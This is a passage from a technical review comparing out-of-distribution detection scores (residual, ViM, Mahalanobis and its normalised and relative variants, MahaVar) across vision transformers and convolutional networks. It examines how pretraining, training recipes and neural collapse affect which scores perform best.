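On VGG-13, logit scores do best on near shift, and scores that use feature geometry do best on far shift. The winning geometric scores are CTM, fDBD and NNGuide, which all depend on the classifier's weights and are not subspace scores. CTM is the largest cosine similarity between the feature and any class's weight vector. fDBD is the feature's average distance to the decision boundaries, divided by its distance from the training mean. NNGuide multiplies the energy score by the similarity to confident training images. The residual, a subspace score, joins them on far shift with only one of the three losses, Deep Gamblers, which adds an option to abstain.

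Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier attribute the change between near and far shift to feature length. Logits grow with feature length, so a far OOD image with an unusually long feature can get a confident score from energy but not from CTM, which ignores length. The rankings alone don't establish this explanation. On an ImageNet ResNet-50, Guan and colleagues found that OOD features were shorter, which would help energy detect them. Measuring feature lengths on VGG-13 would show whether the explanation is correct.

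On the ViT, a residual or reconstruction score is among the winners on near, mid and far shift. pNML also depends partly on the subspace, which strengthens the case for subspace scores. It estimates how easily one extra training example could change the classifier's answer, and it tends to be small for features in the directions where training features vary most. All three of the usual far-shift winners therefore respond to features outside those directions. The pattern is less clear on Tiny ImageNet, where two scores unrelated to subspaces are also among the far-shift winners.

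The scores are harder to tell apart with OpenOOD's two groups, near and far shift, than with three groups, near, mid and far. For the ViT on CIFAR-100 with three groups, kernel PCA alone does best on mid shift, and the residual and ViM do best on far shift. With two groups, eight scores tie on far shift, including the Mahalanobis score. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier take this as evidence for having a mid group. But the two-group version also drops iSUN and both versions of LSUN, which OpenOOD does not use, so some of the difference could come from the missing test sets.

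The PCA error works even better as a score when each class has its own subspace and the detector reconstructs a feature from the subspace of the network's predicted class. This variant beat the ordinary version in all 32 comparisons on convolutional networks and in 26 of 32 on ViTs. Ignoring class therefore hurts subspace scores on both architectures, even where they already perform well.

### Why does the residual rank higher on the fine-tuned ViT?

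On ImageNet with ViT-B/16, the Mahalanobis score clearly beats the residual. On the smaller data sets, the far-shift winners include the residual but not the plain Mahalanobis score. The null space does not explain this difference either. A ViT with 768 features has a null space of at least 758 dimensions with ten classes and at least 568 with 200. But VGG-13 also has more feature dimensions than classes in these tests, and the residual rarely wins there.

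Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier suggest that a fine-tuned ViT may have no null space for OOD inputs. They mean that pretraining has already given the network directions for many kinds of object, so an unfamiliar image still activates some of them. These directions could help the residual detect OOD images. A ViT fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 may keep directions for thousands of things that CIFAR-10 doesn't contain. Its training features would hardly vary along those directions, so PCA would leave them out of the principal subspace, and an image of one of those things would have a large residual. A VGG-13 trained from scratch would have no such directions.

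The same reasoning would explain the weaker result on ImageNet-1K. Training images from 1,000 varied classes use many more of the pretrained directions, which leaves fewer for the residual. Fine-tuning the same pretrained ViT on 10, 100 and 1,000 ImageNet classes, with the same OOD images each time, would test this. If the explanation is right, the residual score should perform worse relative to the Mahalanobis score as the number of classes grows.

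## How much depends on pretraining and training recipe?

Much of the apparent gap between vision transformers and convolutional networks comes from differences in training. Pretraining on ImageNet-21K, which has more than 21,000 classes, changes ViM's results more than switching between the two kinds of network does. A higher learning rate during fine-tuning can ruin a Mahalanobis detector on simple synthetic images while lowering the classifier's accuracy by only half a point. Even among ResNet-50 networks, the ranking of scores depends heavily on the training recipe.

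### The same architectures with and without ImageNet-21K

*In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023), which introduced NINCO, tested eleven scores on 26 ImageNet-1K classifiers. Seven appear twice, once trained on ImageNet-1K alone and once with ImageNet-21K pretraining. The table gives their FPR95 on NINCO without pretraining, then with it. Each figure is the average of the rates for NINCO's 64 classes, and lower is better.

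| Network | Softmax probability | Energy | Mahalanobis | ViM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 69.5 → 51.9 | 68.1 → 36.9 | 60.0 → 27.5 | 69.4 → 32.6 |
| Swin-v2-B | 69.9 → 51.1 | 72.2 → 40.0 | 63.9 → 62.8 | 66.5 → 54.8 |
| DeiT3-B, 384-pixel images | 67.3 → 61.8 | 87.6 → 56.3 | 64.0 → 53.9 | 60.0 → 56.9 |
| DeiT3-B, 224-pixel images | 70.3 → 64.8 | 82.3 → 58.1 | 69.0 → 60.0 | 63.5 → 62.5 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 64.7 → 47.2 | 89.1 → 43.3 | 65.8 → 49.6 | 65.4 → 41.5 |
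| BiT | 78.8 → 67.8 | 82.9 → 63.2 | 83.5 → 50.0 | 73.5 → 40.7 |
| EfficientNetV2-M | 65.3 → 50.7 | 74.5 → 54.1 | 62.5 → 62.9 | 72.5 → 53.5 |

The first four networks are transformers and the last three are convolutional. Without pretraining, ViM's FPR95 averages 64.9% on the transformers and 70.5% on the convolutional networks. With pretraining, the order reverses, and the averages are 51.7% on the transformers and 45.2% on the convolutional networks. Across all seven pairs, pretraining lowers ViM's FPR95 by 18.3 points on average, about three times the difference between the two kinds of network. ViM's FPR95 is almost 29 points lower on a pretrained BiT than on a ViT-B without pretraining.

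The pairs are not perfectly matched, because the networks come from a public library and their training recipes may differ in more than the pretraining data. The pretrained versions also classify ImageNet-1K more accurately, which improves even the softmax probability score by 12.9 points on average.

Among the six networks Wang and colleagues tested, adding a residual to energy helped least on those with ImageNet-21K pretraining. The NINCO pairs are a better test of that pattern, and they mostly confirm it. Moving from energy to ViM lowers FPR95 by an average of 12.3 points without pretraining and 1.3 with it. The gain is larger without pretraining in five of the seven pairs, all but ViT-B and BiT. Energy leaves more room for improvement on the networks without pretraining, where it accepts up to 89% of the OOD images. On the pretrained Swin-v2, adding the residual raises FPR95 from 40.0%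 to 54.8%.

The pretraining data alone do not determine the result. ViT-B and DeiT3-B at 384 pixels are very similar transformers that differ mainly in their training recipe. Both are pretrained on ImageNet-21K, and their accuracies are 86.0% and 86.7%. Yet the Mahalanobis score does worse on DeiT3-B (53.9%) than on ViT-B (27.5%).

ImageNet-21K contains some of NINCO's classes, so the pretrained networks may have seen them before. However, Bitterwolf and colleagues found no substantial difference in how much pretraining helped between these classes and the rest. Learning a class in pretraining also doesn't guarantee that a network will later detect it as out-of-distribution. An ImageNet-21K ViT classifier labels 92% of NINCO's Galápagos fur seal images "fur seal". After fine-tuning on ImageNet-1K, which has a sea lion class but no fur seal class, a ViT with the Mahalanobis score accepts 98%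 of them as in-distribution.

None of the feature scores can be relied on to beat the softmax probability on an arbitrary network. Of the 26 classifiers, the relative Mahalanobis score beats it on 22, ViM on 17, the Mahalanobis score on 15 and KNN on 10.

### Blank images that pass as photographs

Alongside NINCO, Bitterwolf and colleagues provide 17 "unit tests", each with 400 synthetic images that any detector should reject. They include black, white, grey and single-colour images, as well as several kinds of noise. A detector fails a test if it accepts more than 10% of the images.

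ViM, the Mahalanobis score and the relative Mahalanobis score each failed several tests on at least 21 of the 26 classifiers. On a ConvNeXt trained only on ImageNet-1K, ViM and the Mahalanobis score accepted every black, white, grey and single-colour image as in-distribution, while the softmax probability accepted none. With ImageNet-21K pretraining, both scores rejected nearly all the single-colour images but still accepted all the black, white and grey ones. On a pretrained ViT, the Mahalanobis score rejected all four kinds, but ViM still accepted every white image and 46% of the grey ones.

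This limits the earlier finding that subspace scores do best on far shift. A blank image looks less like an ImageNet photograph than any texture does, but its feature can lie at an ordinary distance from a class mean. The failure also matters in practice because a covered or broken camera may produce such images.

### A higher fine-tuning rate breaks the Mahalanobis score

Müller and Hein (2024) studied these failures on 296 ViTs in *How to Train Your ViT for OOD Detection*. Of these, 222 were pretrained with ordinary supervision on ImageNet-1K or ImageNet-21K, with different amounts of augmentation, dropout and weight decay (a penalty that keeps the weights small). Each was then fine-tuned on ImageNet-1K for 20,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.01 or 0.03. The other 74 started from CLIP.

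Twenty-seven ViT-B/16 checkpoints pretrained on ImageNet-21K appear at both rates. The next table gives the Mahalanobis score's average FPR95 for each group.

| Pretraining weight decay | Fine-tuning rate | Networks | NINCO | Unit tests | Range on unit tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 14 | 33.4 | 0.1 | 0–1.0 |
| 0.1 | 0.03 | 14 | 37.9 | 51.7 | 27.5–83.1 |
| 0.03 | 0.01 | 13 | 36.4 | 24.3 | 0–57.0 |
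| 0.03 | 0.03 | 13 | 38.0 | 57.6 | 32.1–77.7 |

With the larger weight decay, tripling the fine-tuning learning rate raises the unit-test FPR95 from almost zero to about 50%. It also worsens the NINCO result by 4.5 points and lowers average accuracy from 83.3% to 82.7%. Both versions start from the same checkpoint, so the learning rate must be the cause. Neither accuracy nor a test on natural photographs would have revealed the problem.

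With the smaller weight decay, the lower rate does not guarantee that a network passes the unit tests. Eight of those 13 networks fail at least four. One of them fails 11 of the 17 tests even though its FPR95 on NINCO is 29.6%, one of only three in the table below 30%.

By contrast, maximum logit on the same 54 networks never accepts more than 2.3% of the unit-test images on average, but it accepts between 43% and 62% of NINCO. Unless the network was trained the right way, a user has to choose between a score that is better on difficult photographs and one that is reliable on trivial inputs. Müller and Hein recommend pretraining with a large weight decay, choosing the checkpoint with the best pretraining accuracy, and fine-tuning it at the small learning rate.

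They suggest that weight decay gives the feature space a useful structure and that a small learning rate during fine-tuning preserves it. Their results before fine-tuning support the first claim. On NINCO, the Mahalanobis score's FPR95 averages 51.1% for checkpoints with the larger weight decay and 70.2% for the others. The second claim fits poorly, because every checkpoint fails the unit tests before fine-tuning, with FPR95 between 46% and almost 100%. Fine-tuning at the small rate must therefore create the ability to pass them rather than preserve it. Measuring the score at intervals during fine-tuning would show whether the higher rate prevents this ability from developing or removes it later.

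ViM is less sensitive to the fine-tuning rate. Augmentation and dropout seem to matter more for it on networks pretrained on ImageNet-21K, probably because it also uses the logits. With ViM, some networks reach an FPR95 below 40% on NINCO, and several of those also pass the unit tests almost perfectly, but many others accept more than 20% of the unit-test images. Energy alone accepts practically none on any network in this group, so the residual must be making a working detector worse. ViM loses its advantage over logit scores on NINCO when the ViTs are trained only on ImageNet-1K.

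### Is CLIP pretraining bad for feature scores?

On the 74 ViTs that started from CLIP, Müller and Hein found that feature scores, including ViM and Mahalanobis, did not improve on logit scores and commonly had an FPR95 above 90%. Maximum logit worked best, and energy with ReAct also did reasonably well. Some of the networks were "soups", made by averaging the weights of several fine-tuned versions. These were among the better detectors with ReAct but failed completely with ViM and KNN.

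Müller and Hein suggest that CLIP's feature space is unsuited to the usual distance scores because CLIP learns by comparing the angles between image and text features. The earlier NINCO results are hard to reconcile with that explanation. Bitterwolf and colleagues tested four other fine-tuned CLIP ViTs, on which ViM scored between 45.8% and 56.9% and the Mahalanobis score between 52.6% and 57.7%. Two had an additional training stage on about 12,000 ImageNet classes, which might have made their features better suited to distance scores. But on the two without it, both scores still beat the softmax probability by 8 to 10 points.

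CLIP pretraining alone therefore can't make a feature score perform badly. The two groups of networks differ in image resolution and fine-tuning recipe, and either might be responsible. Fine-tuning the same CLIP model separately with each recipe would distinguish the two effects.

On NINCO, CLIP without fine-tuning detects out-of-distribution images only about as well as the softmax probability of an ordinary ImageNet-1K classifier. Bitterwolf and colleagues compared CLIP's image features with its text features for the ImageNet class names, and the best result was an FPR95 of 67.1%.

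### One architecture, 56 recipes

In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) held architecture fixed and applied 21 scores to each of 56 ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet-1K with different recipes. The eight test sets include OpenOOD's near-shift and far-shift sets, two sets of small greyscale images (handwritten digits and clothing), and the NINCO unit tests.

They then divided the variation in AUROC among its sources. The kind of test set accounts for 34%, the recipe for 10% and the score for 7%. Another 21% comes from the interaction between recipe and score, meaning that a score does better or worse with particular recipes than its average and the recipe's average would predict. Without the near-shift sets, on which nearly everything does badly, the interaction rises to about a third. AUROC is therefore much harder to predict from the score alone than from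 the score and the network together.

Higher accuracy did not reliably bring better detection. The original ResNet-50 recipe gives 76.2% accuracy and a mean AUROC of 89.1% over all scores and test sets. All ten networks trained with modern recipes designed for high accuracy have a lower mean AUROC, averaging 81.7%. Accuracy itself is probably not the cause, because two networks with almost equal accuracy differ widely in AUROC. One trained with AugMix, which blends several distorted copies of an image, reaches 77.6% accuracy and a mean AUROC of 89.7%, while one trained with a short modern recipe called A3 reaches 77.5% accuracy but a mean AUROC of only 79.1%.

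Two common ingredients, MixUp and CutMix, seem especially harmful. MixUp blends two training images and their labels, and CutMix pastes part of one image into another and mixes the labels in proportion. The TorchVision 2 recipe uses both, along with label smoothing, stronger augmentation and weight averaging. The supplement to *One Model, Many Behaviors* compares these recipes with the original one. The last two columns describe the features, as multiples of the TorchVision 2 values.

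| Recipe | Accuracy | Mean AUROC | Maximum logit, FPR95 on iNaturalist | ReAct, FPR95 | Total feature variance | Effective dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.2 | 89.1 | 30.6 | 16.8 | 4.20 | 0.49 |
| MixUp | 77.6 | 84.1 | 57.7 | 40.5 | 2.39 | 0.37 |
| CutMix | 78.6 | 79.7 | 70.9 | 58.5 | 1.34 | 0.42 |
| TorchVision 2 | 80.9 | 74.3 | 77.5 | 88.6 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

ReAct, one of the leading scores on OpenOOD's ResNet-50, goes from an FPR95 of 17% to 89% with newer training recipes, which change the activation pattern its clipping relies on. Xiong's *Diagnosing Pretrained Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* reports the same drop in detection between older and newer torchvision weights and also traces it to the augmentations. Correcting them improved detection while keeping accuracy high. OpenOOD's ResNet-50 has the accuracy of the older weights, so its ranking may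 not apply to a newer ResNet-50 from the same library.

The effective number of dimensions is $(\sum_i \lambda_i)^2 / \sum_i \lambda_i^2$, where the $\lambda_i$ are the variances along the principal components. It is 4 for four equal variances and 1 if only one of the four is nonzero. TorchVision 2 features have less than a quarter of the original variance, spread over twice as many effective dimensions. A principal subspace of fixed size should then leave out a larger share of the ordinary variation, which would make the residual noisier. This is still a prediction, because Krumpl and colleagues did not test the residual alone.

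They describe KNN, the relative Mahalanobis score and GRAM as comparatively stable across recipes. GRAM compares correlations between activations in many layers. KNN's AUROC over all 56 networks was 87.9%. But SCALE, a method related to ASH, had the best average rank, 5.2 out of 21, even though it performs near its best on the original recipe and varies widely on others. GRAM came second with 6.5.

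Against correctly classified ImageNet images, the softmax probability reached 90.7% and KNN 89.1%. The softmax probability fell to 67.7% against misclassified images, while KNN fell only to 84.0%. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier leave misclassified images out of their comparison, which evidently favours logit scores much more than keeping them would.

Seven of the 56 networks learned their features by contrastive or self-supervised training before receiving a classification layer. None matched the original recipe's mean AUROC. Their means ranged from 79.0% for SupCon, which uses the labels, to 88.0% for SimCLRv2, which does not. MoCo v3 improved from 84.1% after 100 epochs to 85.6% after 1,000. These averages combine all 21 scores, so feature scores may have done better or worse than the others.

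The most direct evidence about architecture comes from a smaller test of four ViT-B/16 networks, all trained only on ImageNet-1K but with different recipes. They were more accurate than the ResNets but no better at OOD detection. KNN and the relative Mahalanobis score again did comparatively well, while scores that reshape activations did much worse. The strong results of transformers in other benchmarks therefore seem to depend on larger pretraining sets.

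### The Mahalanobis score on two ResNet-50s

The training recipe is also the most likely explanation for a disagreement between two benchmarks. Wang and colleagues found that the Mahalanobis score averaged 88.3% AUROC on ResNet-50d. On OpenOOD's ResNet-50, it reached only 55.4% on near shift and 74.3% on far shift. The benchmarks could differ in their test sets, the code that computes the score, or the networks themselves.

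OpenOOD's near-shift figure shouldn't be compared with 88.3%, because it comes from SSB-hard and NINCO, which Wang and colleagues did not use and on which every score does poorly. But both benchmarks include iNaturalist, where the Mahalanobis score reached about 89.5% on ResNet-50d and 63.7% on ResNet-50. Different test sets can't explain that 26-point gap unless the two versions of iNaturalist differ greatly in difficulty.

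The results for the softmax probability suggest that they don't. The table compares its AUROCs on the three shared sets with the residual's, which Gutbrod and colleagues measured on OpenOOD's ResNet-50.

| Test set | Softmax, ResNet-50d | Softmax, ResNet-50 | Residual, ResNet-50d | Residual, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 88.58 | 88.41 | 84.63 | 52.13 |
| OpenImage-O | 84.50 | 84.86 | 87.64 | 61.02 |
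| Textures | 82.75 | 82.43 | 94.62 | 87.81 |

The softmax probability results for the two networks agree to within 0.4 points on every set, while the residual results differ by up to 32.5 points. The residual uses neither class means nor an inverse covariance matrix, so an error in the Mahalanobis code could not lower its results. A feature-extraction error could affect both the residual and Mahalanobis scores, but it would have to leave the softmax probability intact. The simplest explanation is that the two networks' features differ.

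The networks have two known differences. ResNet-50d has a modified design, and its weights give about 80% accuracy instead of 76%. Nobody has separated the effects of design and training. Nobody has run both implementations of the Mahalanobis score on the same weights either, which would show how much the code contributes.

A third network makes the training recipe a more plausible cause than the design. Bitterwolf and colleagues tested an ordinary ResNet-50 with 80.4% accuracy. On NINCO, its AUROC was 75.8% with the Mahalanobis score and 64.6% with ReAct. On OpenOOD's ResNet-50, the near-shift averages were 55.4% with Mahalanobis and 77.4% with ReAct. The comparison is loose because the OpenOOD averages include SSB-hard, but the ranking of the two scores reverses, and an easier test set alone would not cause that.

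Newer training recipes usually lowered the average performance across 21 scores in the ResNet-50 experiments, but the Mahalanobis score performs better on the more accurate networks here, so the average can evidently fall even when particular scores improve.

### Neural collapse and self-duality

Neural collapse is one proposed link between training and the ranking of scores. It can appear when a classifier trains until it makes almost no errors on its training set. The features of each class shrink towards their class mean, and the class means, measured from the overall mean, become equally long and equally far apart. The weight vector of each class comes to point in the same direction as its centred class mean, a property called self-duality. The classifier then essentially chooses the class with the nearest mean.

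A common measure of the departure from self-duality is

$$\Delta = \left\lVert \frac{W}{\lVert W\rVert_F} - \frac{M}{\lVert M\rVert_F} \right\rVert_F^2 ,$$

where the columns of $W$ are the class weight vectors, the columns of $M$ are the centred class means $\mu_k-\mu$, and $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. It is 0 when the weights and means match up to a common scale and 2 when they are unrelated.

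Under full collapse, the training features would occupy only $C$ points. Once centred, these points span at most $C-1$ dimensions, so PCA with $D=C-1$ would recover exactly that span. By self-duality, every $w_k$ would also lie in it. Any direction $z$ orthogonal to the principal subspace would then satisfy $w_k^\top z = 0$ for every class, so the residual would measure exactly the part of a feature that doesn't affect the logits. In a real ResNet-50, however, Zöngür and colleagues found a clear mismatch between the directions the classifier uses and those along which features vary.

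The residual score works only if OOD images leave a residual. A network that has learned to discard everything except class differences would leave none for training images, but it may also discard the unusual properties of a new image. Yang, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Class Subspace*, argue that this happens in networks trained on a single kind of image, because training compresses the features into a low-dimensional class subspace and suppresses the directions that would reveal a change of domain. Under their theory, distance and logit scores then lose sensitivity to such a change.

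The networks of Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier fit this account. Their departure from self-duality was between 0.03 and 0.13 for VGG-13 and between 0.85 and 1.27 for the fine-tuned ViTs. The residual did well on the ViTs but rarely on the nearly self-dual VGG-13 networks, where CTM and fDBD were stronger on far shift. CTM and fDBD both use the classifier weights, which can stand in for the class means under self-duality but are poor substitutes for them on the ViTs.

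This correlation is weak evidence of a cause. The self-duality ranges of the VGG-13 networks and the ViTs do not overlap, so the effect of self-duality cannot be separated from that of architecture, or from that of pretraining, which only the ViTs had. A better test would compare saved copies of a single VGG-13 as training continues past near-perfect training accuracy. If collapse is the cause, the residual should perform worse relative to CTM as $\Delta$ falls, with architecture, data and pretraining unchanged.

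## Do repaired Mahalanobis scores make the residual unnecessary?

Repaired Mahalanobis scores make the residual unnecessary on most ImageNet classifiers. Scaling every feature to length one lowers the Mahalanobis score's average FPR95 to 7 points below ViM's, and ViM had a higher average AUROC than the residual alone on all six networks that Wang and colleagues tested. ViM still does better on a few networks, and residual scores remain among the best on vision transformers fine-tuned for small data sets. MahaVar, a later refinement of the Mahalanobis score, gains about another point of AUROC by adding a term that amounts to a residual under idealised conditions.

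### Why feature length disturbs the Mahalanobis score

In many dimensions, the Gaussian model behind the Mahalanobis score nearly fixes how long a feature can be. If $h$ has mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, with eigenvalues $\lambda_i$, and $\mu_i$ is the coordinate of $\mu$ along the $i$-th eigenvector, then

$$\mathbb{E}\lVert h\rVert^2 = \sum_i (\lambda_i + \mu_i^2), \qquad \operatorname{Var}\lVert h\rVert^2 = \sum_i (2\lambda_i^2 + 4\lambda_i\mu_i^2).$$

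If a feature has 1,024 coordinates, each with mean zero and variance 1, its squared length averages 1,024 with a standard deviation of about 45, so almost every feature has a length between 30 and 34.

Real features vary far more in length. *Mahalanobis++* shows that lengths differ widely both between and within classes for a SwinV2-B, a transformer with 1,024-dimensional features and 87.1% accuracy. Mahalanobis scores rise with feature length, whether or not the image is in-distribution. Doubling the length of every NINCO feature made the detector flag them all as out-of-distribution. Halving the lengths made it accept them all as in-distribution, as did shrinking the features to the zero vector.

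A Mahalanobis detector can accept the zero vector as in-distribution. Averaged over the training set, the squared distance from a feature to its own class mean is $\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma^{-1}\Sigma) = N$, here 1,024, so a threshold that accepts 95% of images will usually be higher than that. If the zero vector's squared distance to class $k$, $\mu_k^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mu_k$, is below the threshold for even one class, the detector accepts the zero vector and everything close to it. Training features with unusually large norms make this more likely because they inflate $\Sigma$, which shrinks the distances.

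This also explains why blank images scored as in-distribution, since they activate the network weakly and tend to produce short features. Before scaling, the Mahalanobis score failed 5 of the 17 NINCO unit tests on a ConvNeXtV2, 10 on a SwinV2 and 14 on a CLIP ViT. After scaling, it passed all 17 on all three models.

Scaling also brings the classes closer to sharing one covariance. On the SwinV2-B, the variance of a class typically differed from the shared variance by about half before scaling and about a third after. On a ViT-B/16 fine-tuned with augreg, a tuned mix of augmentation and regularisation, the difference was only about a fifth both before and after scaling. Plain Mahalanobis already reaches an FPR95 of 31.3% on NINCO with this network.

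A change in fine-tuning alone can undo that. Another ViT-B/16 in the same test started from the same pretrained checkpoint but was fine-tuned with a different learning rate and augmentations. It is slightly more accurate, but plain Mahalanobis has an FPR95 of 69.8% on it. Scaling narrows the gap between the two networks to about 10 points (35.7% and 45.9%).

OOD images do not reliably have shorter or longer features than in-distribution images. Guan and colleagues found shorter OOD features, but on the networks in *Mahalanobis++*, NINCO's OOD images often have longer features than ImageNet images.

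### ViM against the normalised score on 44 networks

The main test in *Mahalanobis++* covers 16 scores, 44 ImageNet classifiers and OpenOOD's five ImageNet test sets. The table gives the average FPR95 over the 44 classifiers; lower is better.

| Score | Near shift | Far shift | All five sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax probability | 65.6 | 44.0 | 52.7 |
| KNN | 69.5 | 35.1 | 48.9 |
| ViM | 62.7 | 28.1 | 41.9 |
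| Mahalanobis | 62.5 | 29.1 | 42.5 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 58.8 | 30.5 | 41.8 |
| Normalised Mahalanobis | **52.9** | **23.0** | **34.9** |
| Relative, on normalised features | 53.3 | 29.3 | 38.9 |

The normalised score leads ViM by 9.8 points on near shift and 5.1 on far shift. Its lead in AUROC is smaller, at 91.2% against 89.1%. It has the lowest FPR95 of all 16 scores on 30 of the 44 networks.

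ViM beats the repaired Mahalanobis score on seven networks, by at most 3.2 points. The seven are two DeiT3 models without ImageNet-21K pretraining, a small ConvNeXtV2, a small EVA-02 (another vision transformer), a CLIP ViT-L/14 and two augreg ViTs. On both augreg ViTs, plain Mahalanobis beats both ViM and the repaired score. On three more networks, ViM trails the repaired score by no more than a point.

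On far shift alone, ViM leads on nine networks, most clearly on a ResNet-50 with 80.9% accuracy, where its FPR95 is 32.4% and the normalised score's is 43.0%. Plain Mahalanobis reaches 32.2%, so normalisation raises FPR95 by almost 11 points on far shift, although it reduces it by 10 points on near shift. Feature length evidently helps to detect far-shift images on this network.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to subspace methods because ViM used features that were not scaled to unit length. Guan and colleagues had already found that feature length also degrades the PCA reconstruction error. A residual computed on unit-length features would be a fairer comparison, but the 16 scores included neither that nor the ordinary residual.

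### Where the normalised score does not lead

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier included two residual scores that correct for feature length, PCA error and kernel PCA, which is a nonlinear residual. On 47 ImageNet classifiers, the normalised Mahalanobis score was the best choice in 34% of the combinations of network and test set, more often than any other score. Plain Mahalanobis was best in 6%, and the remaining 60% was split among all the other scores, including the residuals. Someone who always used the normalised score would therefore miss the best one about two times in three, although a count of wins doesn't show how much worse detection would be.

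On smaller data sets, however, the normalised score beat the plain one in 93% of comparisons on VGG-13 and 61% on fine-tuned ViTs, but it rarely tied with the best scores. On the ViTs, the best scores were often residual or reconstruction scores.

*Mahalanobis++* reports more favourable results for the normalised score on CIFAR-100, where its FPR95 averaged 44.1% over eight networks, compared with 50.9% for KNN and 51.3% for ViM. On a ViT-B/32 the normalised score also beat ViM in AUROC, by 96.8% to 94.6%, so the choice of measure doesn't explain the disagreement. One possible reason is that Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier left out misclassified in-distribution images, which should help ViM through its energy term. That wouldn't explain the success of the residual and kernel PCA, which use no logits. *Mahalanobis++* didn't include either of those in its CIFAR-100 comparison, so the two studies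 don't contradict each other about the residual itself.

### What the relative score subtracts

The relative Mahalanobis score comes from an argument about near shift. Its inventors, according to *Mahalanobis++*, held that a detector should compare the likelihoods of a feature under two models instead of using one likelihood alone. For the Gaussian of class $k$ and the single background Gaussian,

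$$\log\frac{p_k(h)}{p_0(h)} = -\tfrac12\Big[(h-\mu_k)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu_k) - (h-\mu_0)^\top\Sigma_0^{-1}(h-\mu_0)\Big] + \text{const}.$$

The bracket, minimised over the classes, is the relative score.

The subtraction removes every direction along which the class means coincide. The background covariance is $\Sigma_0 = \Sigma + B$, where $B$ is the covariance of the class means and has rank at most $C-1$. When the coordinates are rescaled so that $\Sigma$ becomes the identity, the two distances are equal along every direction where $B$ has zero variance, so they cancel exactly. With 2,048 features and 1,000 classes, this removes at least 1,049 directions.

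The residual does nearly the opposite, since it leaves out the gaps between classes. In the three-dimensional example with two classes, the feature (4, 0, 0.6) had a Mahalanobis score of 36. Its distance to the background is 36.9, so its relative score is −0.9. The class mean has the same relative score, so the relative score can't distinguish the two, although the residual did.

The relative score should therefore help with images that resemble the training set in general but fit no class well, and hurt with images unlike anything in the training set. Averaged over 44 networks, the subtraction has small effects in these directions, lowering FPR95 by 3.7 points on near shift and raising it by 1.4 points on far shift. The effects are much larger on the ResNet-50 with 80.9% accuracy, where FPR95 falls from 75.5% to 64.6% on near shift and rises from 32.2% to 61.2% on far shift.

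Once features have length one, the subtraction brings no average gain on near shift and worsens far-shift results by 6.3 points. Part of its earlier benefit probably came from correcting for length, since an unusually long feature raises both distances. The subtraction remains useful on networks without a large pretraining set. It still improves the normalised score's near-shift FPR95 on 16 of the 20 networks not listed as pretrained on ImageNet-21K or on image–text pairs, but on only 5 of the other 24.

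### Are low-variance directions signal or noise?

ReMaD, the reduced-rank Mahalanobis score of Bolluyt and Comaniciu, discards the directions in which features vary least within a class, while the residual uses little besides those directions. Both choices can be right for the same network only if the problem is how the Mahalanobis score uses those directions.

Suppose the squared displacement of OOD features along some direction averages $r$ times that of in-distribution features. For Gaussian features, the direction adds 1 to the average in-distribution Mahalanobis score and $r$ to the average OOD score, and the in-distribution contribution has a standard deviation of $\sqrt2$. A hundred independent directions with $r=1.5$ put the average scores 50 apart and give the in-distribution score a standard deviation of 14. Adding 400 more with $r=1$ leaves the gap at 50 but raises the standard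 deviation to 32, so the detector gets much worse.

So $r$ matters, not the variance itself. Low variance can make $r$ large because a small displacement is then unusual, but it also exposes the Mahalanobis score to the magnified noise that ReMaD is meant to avoid. This noise argument doesn't apply to the residual, which never divides by a variance and gains nothing from directions without displacement. The residual fails only if OOD features are not displaced in the low-variance directions.

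The results do not settle the question. On ImageNet far shift, ReMaD raised AUROC over plain Mahalanobis from 77.4% to 82.5% with the original CLIP. With two newer encoders of the same type, it raised AUROC from 85.6% to 90.5% (SigLIP 2) and from 82.8% to 90.6% (MetaCLIP 2). On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, every change was smaller than one point. Bolluyt and Comaniciu did not test a residual, so it is unknown how one in the discarded directions would have performed on these encoders.

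One can partly check the decision to discard a direction, without OOD images, by measuring the variance along it on held-out in-distribution images. If that variance is much larger than the training variance, the Mahalanobis weight for that direction is unreliable and dropping the direction is sensible. If the two variances agree, dropping it risks losing signal.

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier tested a related method, projection filtering, which projects features onto a principal subspace that keeps a fixed share of the variance and then computes the usual scores. On convolutional networks, this improved the Mahalanobis score in 50 of 64 comparisons. The filtered score resembles ReMaD, except that PCA selects directions by total variance and ReMaD by variance within classes. The result favours the noise view for these networks, but Kamoi and Kobayashi found a strong signal in the low-variance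 directions of a CIFAR-10 ResNet.

The same projection would be useless for the PCA error, because a feature already in the subspace has no residual. With a separate subspace for each class, however, the PCA error went from one winning group to three on the fine-tuned ViTs. It also joined two new winning groups on the convolutional networks, while Mahalanobis joined none there despite its large gain. This part of the study did not include the normalised Mahalanobis score, which would have been the most interesting comparison for a class-specific residual.

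### A residual inside MahaVar

Kim and Yoon (2026), in *MahaVar*, start from the normalised score and look at the distances to all the class means, not just the nearest. An in-distribution image tends to be close to one mean and far from the rest, which makes its distances vary a lot. The distances of an OOD image are more alike. MahaVar therefore subtracts a multiple of their variance:

$$S_{\text{MahaVar}}(x) = \min_k d_k(x) - \alpha \operatorname{Var}_k\big[d_k(x)\big],$$

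where $d_k$ is the squared Mahalanobis distance to class $k$ on features of length one, and OpenOOD's validation images determine $\alpha$.

In the ideal geometry of neural collapse, the variance is a residual in disguise. Take squared Euclidean distances, a feature $\hat h$ of length one, and class means that all have length $R$, sum to zero and lie equally far apart. Then $d_k = 1 + R^2 - 2\hat h^\top\mu_k$, and if $P$ projects onto the span of the class means,

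$$\operatorname{Var}_k[d_k] = \frac{4}{C}\sum_k (\hat h^\top\mu_k)^2 = \frac{4R^2}{C-1}\lVert P\hat h\rVert^2 = \frac{4R^2}{C-1}\Big(1 - \lVert (I-P)\hat h\rVert^2\Big).$$

Subtracting the variance thus adds a multiple of the squared residual outside the span of the class means. MahaVar would then be a normalised Mahalanobis score plus a residual, much as ViM is an energy score plus a residual.

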